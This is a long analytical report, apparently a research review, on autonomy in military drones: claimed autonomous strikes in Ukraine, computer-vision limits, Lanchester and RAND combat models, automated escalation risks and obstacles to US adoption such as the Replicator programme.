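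Fibre-optic cable has drawbacks that autonomy software doesn't. The reel takes up weight that could go to explosives or a bigger battery. The fibre can snag or break, and its length limits how far the drone can fly. The drone also still needs a pilot, and pilots have become prime targets. An army short of pilots would therefore have reason to want autonomy even if nobody jammed its radios.

For human control, though, fibre is clearly better. The pilot of a fibre-optic drone sees a clear picture until impact and can turn away if a child runs into the road. With terminal guidance, the pilot can do this only while the radio link lasts. Militaries usually argue that software must be able to finish an attack because the link may be jammed, but fibre weakens that argument wherever the cable is long enough. Mesh networks, which Russia has also used, keep a pilot involved too, by having nearby drones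 relay each other's signals.

### How often guided drones hit

Few published figures compare drones with and without guidance, and the best-known come from companies that sell it. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law says that its TFL-1 module, which starts at $150, raises hit rates two to five times while adding 10% to 20% to the price of a drone, Hindustan Times reports. Even at the low end of this claim, doubling the hits for 20% more money would cut the cost of each hit by 40%. A fivefold increase is possible only if pilots without the module hit no more than a fifth of the time, so it can't apply to skilled pilots in places with little jamming.

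The Ukrainian government ran a more independent test in September 2026, described in Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. Brave1 is the government's defence innovation body. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Seven companies had up to three attempts each, and six made the two hits needed to pass.

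This is encouraging for the companies, but three attempts are too few to establish a module's hit rate. A module that hits 70% of the time would pass such a test 78% of the time, and one that hits half the time would pass half the time. If all seven modules hit only half the time, there would still be about a 6% chance of six or more passing. The published rules also don't mention jamming, smoke or decoys.

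The ministry said that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year but gave no starting number, so the rise could have been from ten hits a month to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. The increase is also not a measure of accuracy, because the army may have fitted guidance to many more drones.

It is just as unclear how many drones carry guidance. Ukrainian forces use more than 70 types of AI or machine-vision systems to strike targets, and more than 200 companies make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). These figures count products and companies rather than drones, and one popular model could outnumber all the others combined. Steckler writes that many FPV drones now have some AI, but most are still only as effective as their pilots.

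The September test also shows how easily terminal guidance can become target selection. The ministry says that a person decides whether to use the technology, but the drone had to detect the vehicle as well as follow it. If there is only one vehicle on the range, the drone selects it by finding it. On a road with a military truck, an ambulance and a tractor, a drone searching for a vehicle by itself would have to choose among them, unless the pilot had already marked one.

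### Drones said to have chosen their own targets

The earliest claim from Ukraine comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the drone maker Aero Center. He said in June 2026 that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters had flown several kilometres to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which they found and attacked targets by themselves (SOFX, *Ukraine's AI Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*). Two Russian soldiers reportedly died. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says that, "if true", this is the most concrete confirmation yet of a machine deciding to kill a human.

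That condition matters because the claim comes from one man in the defence industry, as Small Wars Journal also points out, and he made it to a journalist at an embassy press event. The drones had no link to their operators, so the operators could not have watched the attack through the drones' cameras, and someone else must have seen the soldiers die. The date is also a little odd. Kokhanovskyy placed the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in the summer of 2023, about three years before he spoke. The story may still be true, and the technology it requires is not exotic. Kokhanovskyy also called the attack a one-time test.

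Fedorov's account of a later Ukrainian weapon is somewhat stronger, because he ran the defence ministry at the time. He told Kramer that Ukraine had tested a drone in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. He said the drone chooses its own targets and has no radio link to a pilot, but did not describe what it hit. He also named the drone among the technologies he might work on if he moved to the private sector, so he may not be entirely neutral.

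### The Zaporizhzhia strike

In the best-documented recent case, on 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. It failed to get around a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that operators had sent the drone to that station and that its software then chose what to hit there, most likely propane tanks.

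The Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators behind this account had several kinds of evidence:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- About six drones flew together, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- Recovered drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer's memory was not encrypted. Specialists said that it held pictures of the terrain along the route, and code showing which objects the drone was to recognise and attack.

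The first two points show that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone that only flies to preset coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was a Jetson Orin, but a drone can use one just to navigate, by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. American cruise missiles used a similar method decades ago. So the main evidence that the drone chose its target is the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described.

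Journalists saw the remains of two similar drones that had not exploded. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. Other outlets repeated the story, for example in Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), but they relied on the same investigation, so they don't confirm it independently. It seems very likely that Russia is sending pilotless drones into the city, and likely that it is testing target recognition on them. It is less certain what this particular drone was aiming at in its last seconds.

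Even if the account is fully accurate, the software only picked an object within a petrol station that people had chosen. Under the American directive, an operator who selects a "specific target group" has selected the target, and the tanks at a single petrol station are arguably such a group. The ICRC's definition fits the drone better, since nobody chose the exact object or the moment of the strike.

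The case also does not show that AI mistook civilians for soldiers. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed these drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. People decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and a human pilot might have carried out the attack more successfully. But autonomy removed the chance for someone to see people sheltering by the wall and turn the drone away.

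Russia has put the same kind of computer in other weapons. Ukrainian intelligence found one in the V2U attack drone, which can reportedly navigate and select targets by itself, and Ukrainian air defences brought down an MS001 drone containing one in the Sumy region (International Business Times, *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*). In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence reported finding one in a new cruise missile, the S-71M, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. These finds show that Russia can get the hardware despite export restrictions, but they are much weaker evidence of what software each weapon ran or how well it worked. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine vision could not yet tell targets apart without human help.

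### Drones that work together

The six or so drones over Zaporizhzhia were probably not a swarm. If they really sent no radio signals, they had no obvious way to coordinate which tank each would hit.

Few reports describe real coordination between drones in combat. Israel reportedly used an AI-guided swarm over Gaza in May 2021, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that AI-powered swarms had entered the battlefield in Ukraine. But in October 2025, Scharre described the tens of thousands of drones at the Ukrainian front as mostly remote-controlled and not really cooperating. Both accounts of Ukraine could be true if a few units coordinate a handful of drones while everyone else flies them one at a time. Press reports also often leave it unclear whether drones divide up targets people have chosen or choose targets together.

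### What a small drone can recognise

Picking its own targets is much harder for a drone than following a marked truck, and the drone has to do it with cheap equipment. Part of the difficulty is optical. The table shows roughly how many pixels across an object would be in a picture 1,280 pixels wide, taken by a camera with a 60-degree field of view.

| Object | At 500 metres | At 100 metres | At 50 metres |
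|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle six metres long, from the side | 13 | 67 | 133 |
| Person half a metre wide | 1 | 6 | 11 |

At 500 metres, the distance in the Ukrainian test, the software might find a moving vehicle, but a person is only about one pixel wide. At 50 metres, a person is 11 pixels wide, which may still not be enough to tell a rifle from a shovel, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second would reach them in two and a half seconds. A narrower lens would help, but it would make the target easier to lose. A sharper camera would also help, but it would produce more data to process.

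More processing needs a heavier computer and more power, but a small drone can carry little extra weight and has little power to spare. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that fit on such small computers perform roughly 30% worse than laboratory versions. Models that can reason about a scene are slower still. If one took five seconds to interpret a picture, the drone would fly another 100 metres in that time. A larger aircraft can carry a better computer and several kinds of sensor, but it costs too much to use up by the thousand.

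Rain, dust and smoke make all of this worse. A drone that navigates by stored pictures can also get lost after snow has fallen or shells have flattened a village. Steckler points out that Waymo's driverless taxis still rely on human help in difficult situations, even though they carry far more equipment than a drone and drive on roads the company has checked.

An enemy will also try to fool the software. US Marines did this to an AI surveillance system in a test by, for example, creeping up on it under a cardboard box. A human guard would have found a moving box suspicious, but the software had learned to recognize people walking. Armies could use painted panels, nets and wooden tanks, and could film these decoys beforehand to check which ones a captured enemy drone classifies as real targets.

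Wrecked tanks can mislead a drone as much as fake ones. If an area contains ten working tanks and forty wrecks, a drone that can't tell them apart will waste four attacks out of five. A pilot who has flown there for a week knows which tanks haven't moved. The drone's software could use the same information if someone loaded the positions of known wrecks before each flight, so this may be one of the easier problems to reduce.

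Telling fighters from civilians is harder because, as with the man carrying a crate, the image often doesn't show which one a person is. Steckler counts this among the contextual decisions that need more sophisticated models, and says that systems combining vision with language-based reasoning are still largely confined to simulations and demonstrations.

Kramer reports that some experts nevertheless think armies should one day be required to put AI in their weapons, because an artillery shell can't see what it is about to hit. This is a good argument for software that looks for reasons to break off an attack, but not for software that looks only for a target. A drone that can recognise propane tanks but not people will hit a tank even when people are beside it, just as a shell would.

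### Who chose the target and who could have stopped the attack

| Case | Who chose the target | Who could have stopped the attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Software classified it; the crew decided to fire | The crew, for about a minute | Official inquiry |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | UN report that describes no specific autonomous attack |
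| Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut | Software, within an area people chose | Nobody, once the drones were on their own | One maker's claim |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | Software | Probably nobody after launch | Former minister's statement |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | People chose the petrol station; software probably chose the object | Nobody after launch | Wreckage, examined mainly by Ukraine |
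| Drone with terminal guidance | The pilot | The pilot, until the link fails | Tests and widespread reports of use |
| Fibre-optic drone | The pilot | The pilot, unless the cable breaks | Widespread reports of use |

The two middle columns don't always match. The Patriot crew could have stopped an attack on a target that software had identified, while a drone pilot who loses the link can't stop an attack on a target she chose herself. Her drone would satisfy a rule that a human must select the target, but not a rule that a human must always be able to intervene.

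If the reports are accurate, the drones at Bakhmut, in Crimea and in Zaporizhzhia lacked both safeguards to some degree. All three cases involve tests or experimental weapons, and together they account for about five reported deaths in a war in which drones kill people every day. A pilot picks the target for nearly all of the other drones, and the most common form of autonomy begins only after the pilot has chosen.

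## Models of how AI could change combat

No war has yet had thousands of autonomous weapons on both sides, so analysts can't learn from the fighting in Ukraine how one would go, and have used equations and reasoning instead. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, divides war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence.

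They call the result a preliminary assessment and conclude only that the US military "might need to" change how it operates. ScienceBlog's detailed summary of the report, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, sounds much more confident. An earlier RAND study, *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), listed deep uncertainty about AI's effects among its most important findings.

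### Lanchester's laws

The trade-off between quantity and quality has the clearest mathematical model. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modeled how two forces shrink as they shoot at each other. If 100 aircraft meet 250 drones, and each aircraft destroys enemies four times as fast as each drone does, either side can win, depending on how they fight.

Let *A* be the number of aircraft and *D* the number of drones. Each aircraft can destroy *a* drones a minute, and each drone can destroy *d* aircraft a minute. If every aircraft and drone aims at one enemy at a time and switches once that enemy is destroyed, the drones lose *aA* a minute and the aircraft lose *dD*. Dividing one rate by the other and integrating shows that *aA*² − *dD*² stays the same throughout the fight, which is the square law. Here *aA*² starts at 4 × 100² = 40,000 and *dD*² at 250² =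 62,500, so the drones win. The difference is 22,500, so √22,500 = 150 drones survive.

Numbers count twice here, because a larger force fires more shots and the enemy's shots also destroy a smaller fraction of it.

The linear law applies when both sides fire blindly into an area. Adding drones then also gives stray shots more targets to hit, which cancels one of the two benefits of numbers. The drones lose *aAD* a minute, the aircraft lose *dAD*, and the constant quantity becomes *aA* − *dD*. The aircraft start with 4 × 100 = 400 against the drones' 250, so they win with about 37 left. A series of one-on-one duels gives the same result.

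Even with aimed fire, the larger force has to get all its units into the fight together. If the 250 drones arrive in two waves of 125, the aircraft defeat both waves, with 78 aircraft left after the first and 47 after the second. The US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* adds that concentrating forces stops helping once there is no room for another unit to move and fire.

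A concentrated force is also an easy target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Beast in the Machine* cites the military historian Trevor Dupuy, who found that armies spread out as weapons became more lethal. The article predicts that long-range robotic weapons will concentrate their fire without bunching together, which would preserve the square law's advantage if their communications kept working.

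Neither law fits a drone that destroys itself when it attacks. If 250 such drones each had a 30% chance of destroying an aircraft, they would destroy 75 aircraft on average, however long the battle lasted, because each drone can attack only once.

### RAND's 950 drones

RAND's example pits 300 very capable autonomous fighters against 950 cheaper drones. Each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. According to ScienceBlog, that ratio is based on the rough advantage Germany's Me 262 jet had over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. The square root of nine is three, so under the square law the drones win because they outnumber the fighters by more than three to one. RAND's analysts think nine to one is probably about the best anyone could achieve against a sophisticated opponent.

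The break-even point is therefore 900 drones, and 950 is only slightly above it. The table shows how small changes affect the result.

| Fight | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 aircraft, four times as effective, against 250 drones | Drones win, 150 left | Aircraft win, 37 left |
| The same, with the drones in two equal waves | Aircraft win, 47 left | Aircraft win, 37 left |
| 300 fighters, nine times as effective, against 950 drones | Drones win, 304 left | Fighters win, 194 left |
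| The same, after 60 drones are lost on the way | Fighters win, 45 left | Fighters win, 201 left |

The swarm wins "every time", as ScienceBlog puts it, only because the equations don't include chance. They also have no term for range, though fighters with longer-range missiles might well shoot down 60 drones before the rest could fire back. Nor do they include fuel, bases, ammunition or the problem of finding the enemy.

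The summary's claim that the fighters kill nine enemies for every fighter lost is also misleading, because that ratio can only hold when the two sides are equal in number. In the square-law battle, the fighters destroy 646 drones and lose all 300 fighters, a ratio of about two to one. At nine to one, they would destroy all 950 drones and lose only 106 fighters.

In RAND's cost argument, a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost an estimated 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20. It needs no cockpit or ejection seat, and an air force could store it for years like a missile instead of flying it constantly to train pilots. A country could buy 4.7 robotic fighters for the price of one crewed fighter. Under the square law, it would need only three to offset a nine-to-one disadvantage. Under the linear law, it would need nine, so crewed fighters would be the better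 purchase.

The square-law advantage would also disappear if the robotic fighter became 57% more expensive. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* finds that autonomous aircraft could be a more affordable alternative to crewed fighters but includes a warning about their cost. Its comparison also excludes development and upkeep, which make up a large part of the Pentagon's spending on fighters. RAND likewise advises the Pentagon against adding expensive features to every drone.

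Newer simulations include some of what Lanchester left out. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates an attacking swarm flying at a valuable target and a defending swarm flying out to meet it. It varies the number of drones and the range and rate of fire of their weapons. If the range is short compared with the width of the swarms, only the drones at the edges can fight, so extra drones in the middle should help less than the square law suggests.

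But adding detail to a model can introduce new mistakes. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) compared simplified models of a similar battle with a simulation in which drones are destroyed at random. In one simplified model, a drone's chance of having survived had no effect on how strongly it repelled attackers. The software that planned the defence therefore used defenders that were almost certainly destroyed to keep pushing attackers away, which the paper calls "ghost herding". Models that connected survival to movement could reproduce the results of the random simulation. The choice of model substantially changed both the target's predicted chance of survival and the number of defenders that seemed necessary, so a planner who used the wrong model could buy far too few drones.

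Some evidence supports the case for quantity. Scharre told Rodriguez that Ukraine had practically neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet by spending a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats, which sank or damaged several warships worth hundreds of millions. But these boats attack only once, so their success supports the argument about cost better than it supports the square law. The winner must also replace its losses to be able to fight again, and in RAND's example there are 646 of them. In June 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) noted that drones had not proved survivable and urged the United States to build up the industry needed to replace them quickly.

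### Hiding and finding

AI can search pictures and signals much faster than people. Scharre writes in *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book on AI and power, that the battlefield will probably become more transparent, making forces harder to hide. He expects camouflage and decoys to become more valuable as a result.

Burdette and colleagues put more weight on deception. They describe "fog of war machines", AI systems that would plan an army's deception much as other software plans its attacks. Such a system might move real launchers when no satellite is overhead, send out decoys, generate fake radio traffic, and sometimes reveal a real unit to make the enemy doubt what it knew. These tricks are old, but commanders have rarely coordinated them well, and some famous deceptions depended on talented amateurs.

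The idea predates the 2026 RAND report. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued in *Military Deception* that technologies of misdirection were winning. In their full article in War on the Rocks, they suggest that an army could plant signs of forgery in its own genuine signals, so that an enemy would struggle to collect the authentic examples it needs to train a detector. Edward Geist also worked on the RAND report, so the two publications are not independent support for the idea.

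RAND's mathematical argument is that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning that nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly as the problem grows. If three sensors each report 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match the reports that might belong together. But an NP-hard problem can still be manageable in practice. Planning delivery routes is also NP-hard, and delivery companies manage well enough with good approximations.

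RAND also argues, more convincingly, that even a superintelligent machine can't analyse information it doesn't have. If a real launcher and a decoy look the same to every available sensor, more computing power won't help tell them apart. The side that is hiding therefore has to fool all the sensors at once. An inflatable launcher may look right in a photograph but be exposed because it is too cold in infrared or because no vehicles come to refuel it.

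The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021) uses the phrase "find and fool" to cover both detection and deception. It describes AI as excellent at finding things in clutter but easy to deceive. This is plausible for the front in Ukraine too. Scharre told Rodriguez that neither side there can gather troops for an assault without drones seeing them. A thousand soldiers are hard to conceal, but a few launchers among many decoys could remain hard to identify even when all of them are in view.

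### Who gives the orders

Burdette and colleagues expect armed forces to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. They expect this even though AI might allow one headquarters to direct an entire army, or every small unit to act for itself. Their reason is that units at the front and their headquarters each know things the other doesn't. Better software would help both of them think, but it wouldn't remove that difference.

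Scharre explains the organisation of armies differently. He told Rodriguez that they have squads, platoons and companies mainly because no commander can personally direct 10,000 soldiers, a limit a machine might not have. He gives the example of a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls, which people would find hopeless but a swarm might coordinate well.

The disagreement is about whether commanders lack brainpower or information, which depends partly on their radio links. If 10,000 drones each sent two megabits of video a second, headquarters would have to receive 20 gigabits a second, which is unrealistic for battlefield radios even without jamming. The drones could send short descriptions instead, but their own software would then have to choose what to report. RAND's answer therefore seems more likely to be right against an enemy with good jammers, while Scharre's swarm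 would be easier to run where communications are safe.

With machines, mission command would mean giving a swarm an objective, an area and some limits, and leaving it to do the rest. A person would still be in charge in some sense, but this would count as meaningful human control only under the looser reading of that term.

### Fewer flaws for attackers to find

Burdette and colleagues are surprisingly optimistic about cyber defence. Attackers have an advantage today because they need only one vulnerability among millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect everything. AI could reduce that advantage by helping programmers write software with far fewer vulnerabilities.

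Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If better programming removes 90 of the vulnerabilities, the chance falls to 40%. But if the attacker also uses AI, and this raises the chance of finding each remaining vulnerability to 20%, the chance of finding at least one rises to 89%.

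The defender therefore gains only if AI removes vulnerabilities faster than it helps attackers find the rest. Recent trials don't settle this, because the skill that let models break into AISI's simulated networks also helped Mozilla fix Firefox. Armed forces keep ships and aircraft for decades, with software written before these tools existed, so attackers could well benefit first, even if RAND is right about the long run.

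RAND adds that the defender's AI is a new target. An attacker who took over the program that monitors a network could use its access to reach everything else.

### The race for speed

A speed advantage could also change who controls the fighting. Scharre describes a possible "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow, though he puts it decades away. The argument runs roughly as follows:

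1. The side that reacts faster has an advantage.
2. Waiting for a person's approval takes time.
3. A side that removes this step therefore gains an advantage, even if some of its decisions get worse.
4. The other side must also remove it or risk losing.
5. Two automated forces may then escalate a fight before anyone understands what is happening.

Robert Work, a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, worried about the fourth step. He asked how the United States should respond to rivals whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

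The third step is the doubtful one. In Lanchester's square law, doubling a force's rate of fire helps it as much as having 41% more units. But if a force doubled its rate of fire by removing the human check, and this also halved the share of its shots aimed at real enemies, it would gain nothing. If the benefit of speed outweighs the harm from mistakes, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by removing its checks whatever the other does, and both may end up in a war that neither can control. If the harm from mistakes is greater, a careful side has no reason to copy a reckless one.

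The time the check takes also matters. A drone flying 100 kilometres at 150 kilometres an hour needs 40 minutes to reach its target, so a minute spent on approval hardly delays the attack. But a ship with a missile seconds away can't wait a minute for approval to defend itself.

Scharre calls the danger in the fifth step a "flash war", after stock market flash crashes. Trading programs buy and sell within milliseconds, each reacting to what the others have just done. On 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by more than 5% in minutes and then recovered almost as quickly.

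Two rival navies might have armed drones patrolling the same strait. One drone swerves to avoid a collision, and the other side's software mistakes this for an attack and fires a shot. Each side's software is set to fire back twice as many shots as it just received, and each reply takes two seconds. Twenty seconds after the first shot, the reply would be 1,024 shots, and an officer might still be trying to find out why the first drone swerved.

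Real forces would run out of ammunition, and their programs would probably have other limits. Cyber weapons have fewer physical limits. People designed each version of Conficker, a worm that spread across the internet. Scharre asks whether future malware could adapt by itself, in which case its makers might have trouble predicting or stopping it.

### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges respond to crashes with circuit breakers, rules that stop trading when prices move too far too fast. Scharre favours something similar for war but admits to Rodriguez that there is no good way to pause the fighting. No outside authority can stop both sides at once, as an exchange can with traders, and a side that stops while the other keeps firing could lose its ships.

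A country could still limit its own weapons. In the example of the strait, it could let drones shoot at whatever is attacking them but require a person to approve any attack on other ships or on the coast. It could also limit the size of an automatic reply. Whether the exchange grows depends on both sides' reply rates multiplied together. If one navy always answers with twice as many shots but the other answers with 40% as many, each full round is 80% as large as the last (2 × 0.4), so the fighting dies down. The restrained navy would take more hits than it returned. Commanders might accept that over a peacetime incident but would be unlikely to in the middle of a war.

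The main reply to the speed argument is that armed forces choose where to allow speed. Scharre himself says militaries can choose how to use the technology, and that using it well usually matters more than having it first. He thinks people might act more like coaches, who change the plan without controlling each move. Navies already do something like this when they switch on automatic missile defences, where seconds matter, but keep people involved in planning strikes.

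This reply works better for slow decisions than for fast ones. A government has little reason to automate a choice it has hours to make, and doing so could remove the kind of human judgment that has mattered in nuclear warning. In 1983, Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov saw a warning that the United States had launched five missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would be much larger and did not report the warning as an attack. Developers could not easily test whether an AI would have made the same judgment, because there are no examples of a surprise nuclear attack to train it on.

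Faulty data would be another problem. Scharre describes VRYAN, a 1980s Soviet system for detecting signs of a coming American attack, such as growing stocks in blood banks. KGB officers had an incentive to supply reports, so they sent in bogus information, which more computing power would not have corrected.

AI could also affect whether wars start. A government can count its rival's ships and aircraft, but it can't easily tell whose swarm software is better, and overconfidence on either side could lead to war. But better surveillance could make surprise attacks harder. Scharre finds both arguments plausible and does not say which effect would be larger. In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Black (2026) also worries that AI could spread military power to more states and armed groups, and thinks this would increase instability unless governments manage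 it carefully.

### A revolution or a better version of the same thing

The sceptics doubt that AI will change war as much as these models assume. CSET considers whether AI will bring a revolution in military affairs, a change so great that it makes earlier ways of fighting obsolete. Such a revolution needs new technology, new military systems built on it, new ways of operating, and new kinds of organisation. CSET sees uneven progress on the first two and very little on the others, so it expects AI mainly to improve existing ways of fighting over the next decade or so.

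CSET's main historical example is the aircraft carrier. The American and Japanese navies both had advanced carriers and aircraft, but in its account the United States gained a decisive advantage by developing better ways to organise and use them.

CSET's technical evidence is dated. It describes AI-enabled wingmen and command networks as still at an early stage, and it predates models that can take over a simulated company network without help. Its point about organisation holds up better, since Maven has greatly reduced the number of staff needed for targeting without changing the steps much.

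The war in Ukraine also gives the sceptics some support. In February 2024, CNAS (2024) described the drones used there as an evolution in warfare, because people piloted most of them, they did not work together as networks, and they had not given either side a decisive advantage. Terminal guidance has since become routine, but pilots still choose most of the targets.

Hinote and Ryan (2024), writing for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, disagree, arguing that uncrewed systems appear to be one of the rare technologies that disrupt how wars start, how armies fight them and how they end. They also quote a warning that relying on expensive fleets with large crews may already be a losing strategy. Their case does not depend on drones choosing their own targets. A cheap drone with a human pilot can make an expensive tank a poor purchase, so drones could revolutionize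 combat even if AI does not.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a revolution. Payne, in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that nuclear weapons may have been less revolutionary than AI because people still made the strategic decisions, with human fears and judgment. By his test, a machine that decided when to escalate would be revolutionary even if it used ordinary missiles. To meet CSET's test, the machine would have to make the old way of fighting obsolete.

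CSET suggests watching for methods that can test AI reliably at scale, and for new military doctrine that changes how forces train and organise. Burdette and colleagues are more hopeful about the technology but also see organisation as at least as hard a problem. They think the advantage might go to the side that manages the transition best. For the Pentagon, this would mean buying aircraft it expects to lose and planning deception from the start of a campaign. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, similarly concludes that the Pentagon will have to keep changing its culture to become more agile.

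## Case studies of what slows military adoption

Armed forces often get new capabilities in a different order from the one in which engineers develop them. In Iraq in 2006, the US Army paired Apache attack helicopters with drones. The brigade's commander said this raised the success rate of missions from 80% to as much as 95%. But the Army's main attempt to make such pairing routine failed in 2025. That summer, a small American company won a contract for LUCAS, its copy of Iran's Shahed drone. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later.

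Both cases appear in a 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who interviewed Pentagon officials, Ukrainian soldiers and people in the drone industry. He uses autonomous drones to examine why the US military is slow to adopt AI. He considers these drones among the hardest applications of AI, so the delays he describes are probably longer than those for most software.

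### Eight barriers

Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight overlapping groups. The table gives an example of each and what he expects would happen to it in a total war against a rival such as China.

| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The Navy captures only a tiny share of the data its warships produce, which leaves less to train AI on | More money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
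| Cultural | The Army kept pairing Apaches with an ageing drone that units left at home | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
| Bureaucratic | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one loitering munition | Much faster |
| Political | Congressional committees repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone to pay for a better one | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Output would rise, but some parts would stay scarce for years |
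| Testing | The Navy first flew its Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter in 2013 but did not clear it for operations until 2019 | Faster, though weapons would still need to be reasonably safe |
| Integration | A warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 put off an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat | Still hard, however urgent the need |
| Oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Some approvals would speed up, but commanders would keep the final say |

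War would therefore overcome reluctance to adopt new weapons faster than it would provide missing parts or experience. The United States created its War Production Board within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor. But it rushed the B-29 bomber into production before it had finished testing it, and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

Practical problems and the Army's own incentives shaped the helicopter case, not just officers' dislike of new technology. From 2014, the Army put Shadow drones under the same command as its Apaches. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apache could, and the helicopter crews were too busy to manage it. Some units stopped taking it on combat deployments. But the Army rewarded people who persisted and reported success. It named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its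 commitment to the pairing, and was still publishing papers praising the pairing months after announcing that it would end the programme.

The units that left their Shadows behind were probably right. Some of what looks like cultural resistance is accurate feedback about a poor product, and an army that overrides it may field equipment that its units don't use. This is why Steckler would keep some of the barriers. In May 2025, the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. That could get weapons to units sooner, but it could also make more captains distrust those weapons.

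Steckler does not measure how much delay each of the eight barriers causes, and some of his evidence for them overlaps. He uses one disappointing programme, Replicator, to illustrate at least four of them.

### Replicator

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, promised to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. They were to be "attritable", or cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. They were meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, and to make an enemy spend expensive missiles on cheap targets.

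By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had apparently delivered only hundreds of drones. The exact number is secret, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) takes its estimate from one former official, but DefenseScoop (2025) heard similar accounts from several current and former officials. Even T.S. Allen, the programme's former director, said his team had delivered hundreds (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). Allen also said the goal was on track when he left a few months earlier. Maher describes that goal as *procuring* thousands, which is easier than fielding them because a signed order can count long before a unit has the drone.

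Officials had sounded more confident beforehand. Two months before the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that Replicator had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands of autonomous systems, Responsible Statecraft reports. A study from Harvard's Belfer Center repeated an assurance from the Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the programme, that deliveries were on schedule. Outsiders had little to check the unit's claims against, and some members of Congress complained that they had trouble getting information about Replicator.

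Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason for the shortfall. Hicks had paid for Replicator from the armed services' existing budgets to avoid creating new bureaucracy. The services then insisted on using their existing types of contract, and a committee drawn from them chose the aircraft. Most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each and had struggled against jamming in Ukraine. Units that received the new systems got no new doctrine on how to use them.

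Slow contracting and limited factory capacity, which Steckler also blames, seem more likely than a lack of money to explain the small number of systems. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million to Replicator from other programmes and secured another $200 million for 2024. Together, these sums would have paid for 5,000 Switchblades, even at their high price. Replicator also had to pay for other drones, uncrewed boats and software, but a budget of that size should still have bought more than hundreds of systems. However, the two officials may have had reasons to blame procedures rather than their own choices.

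### The programmes that followed

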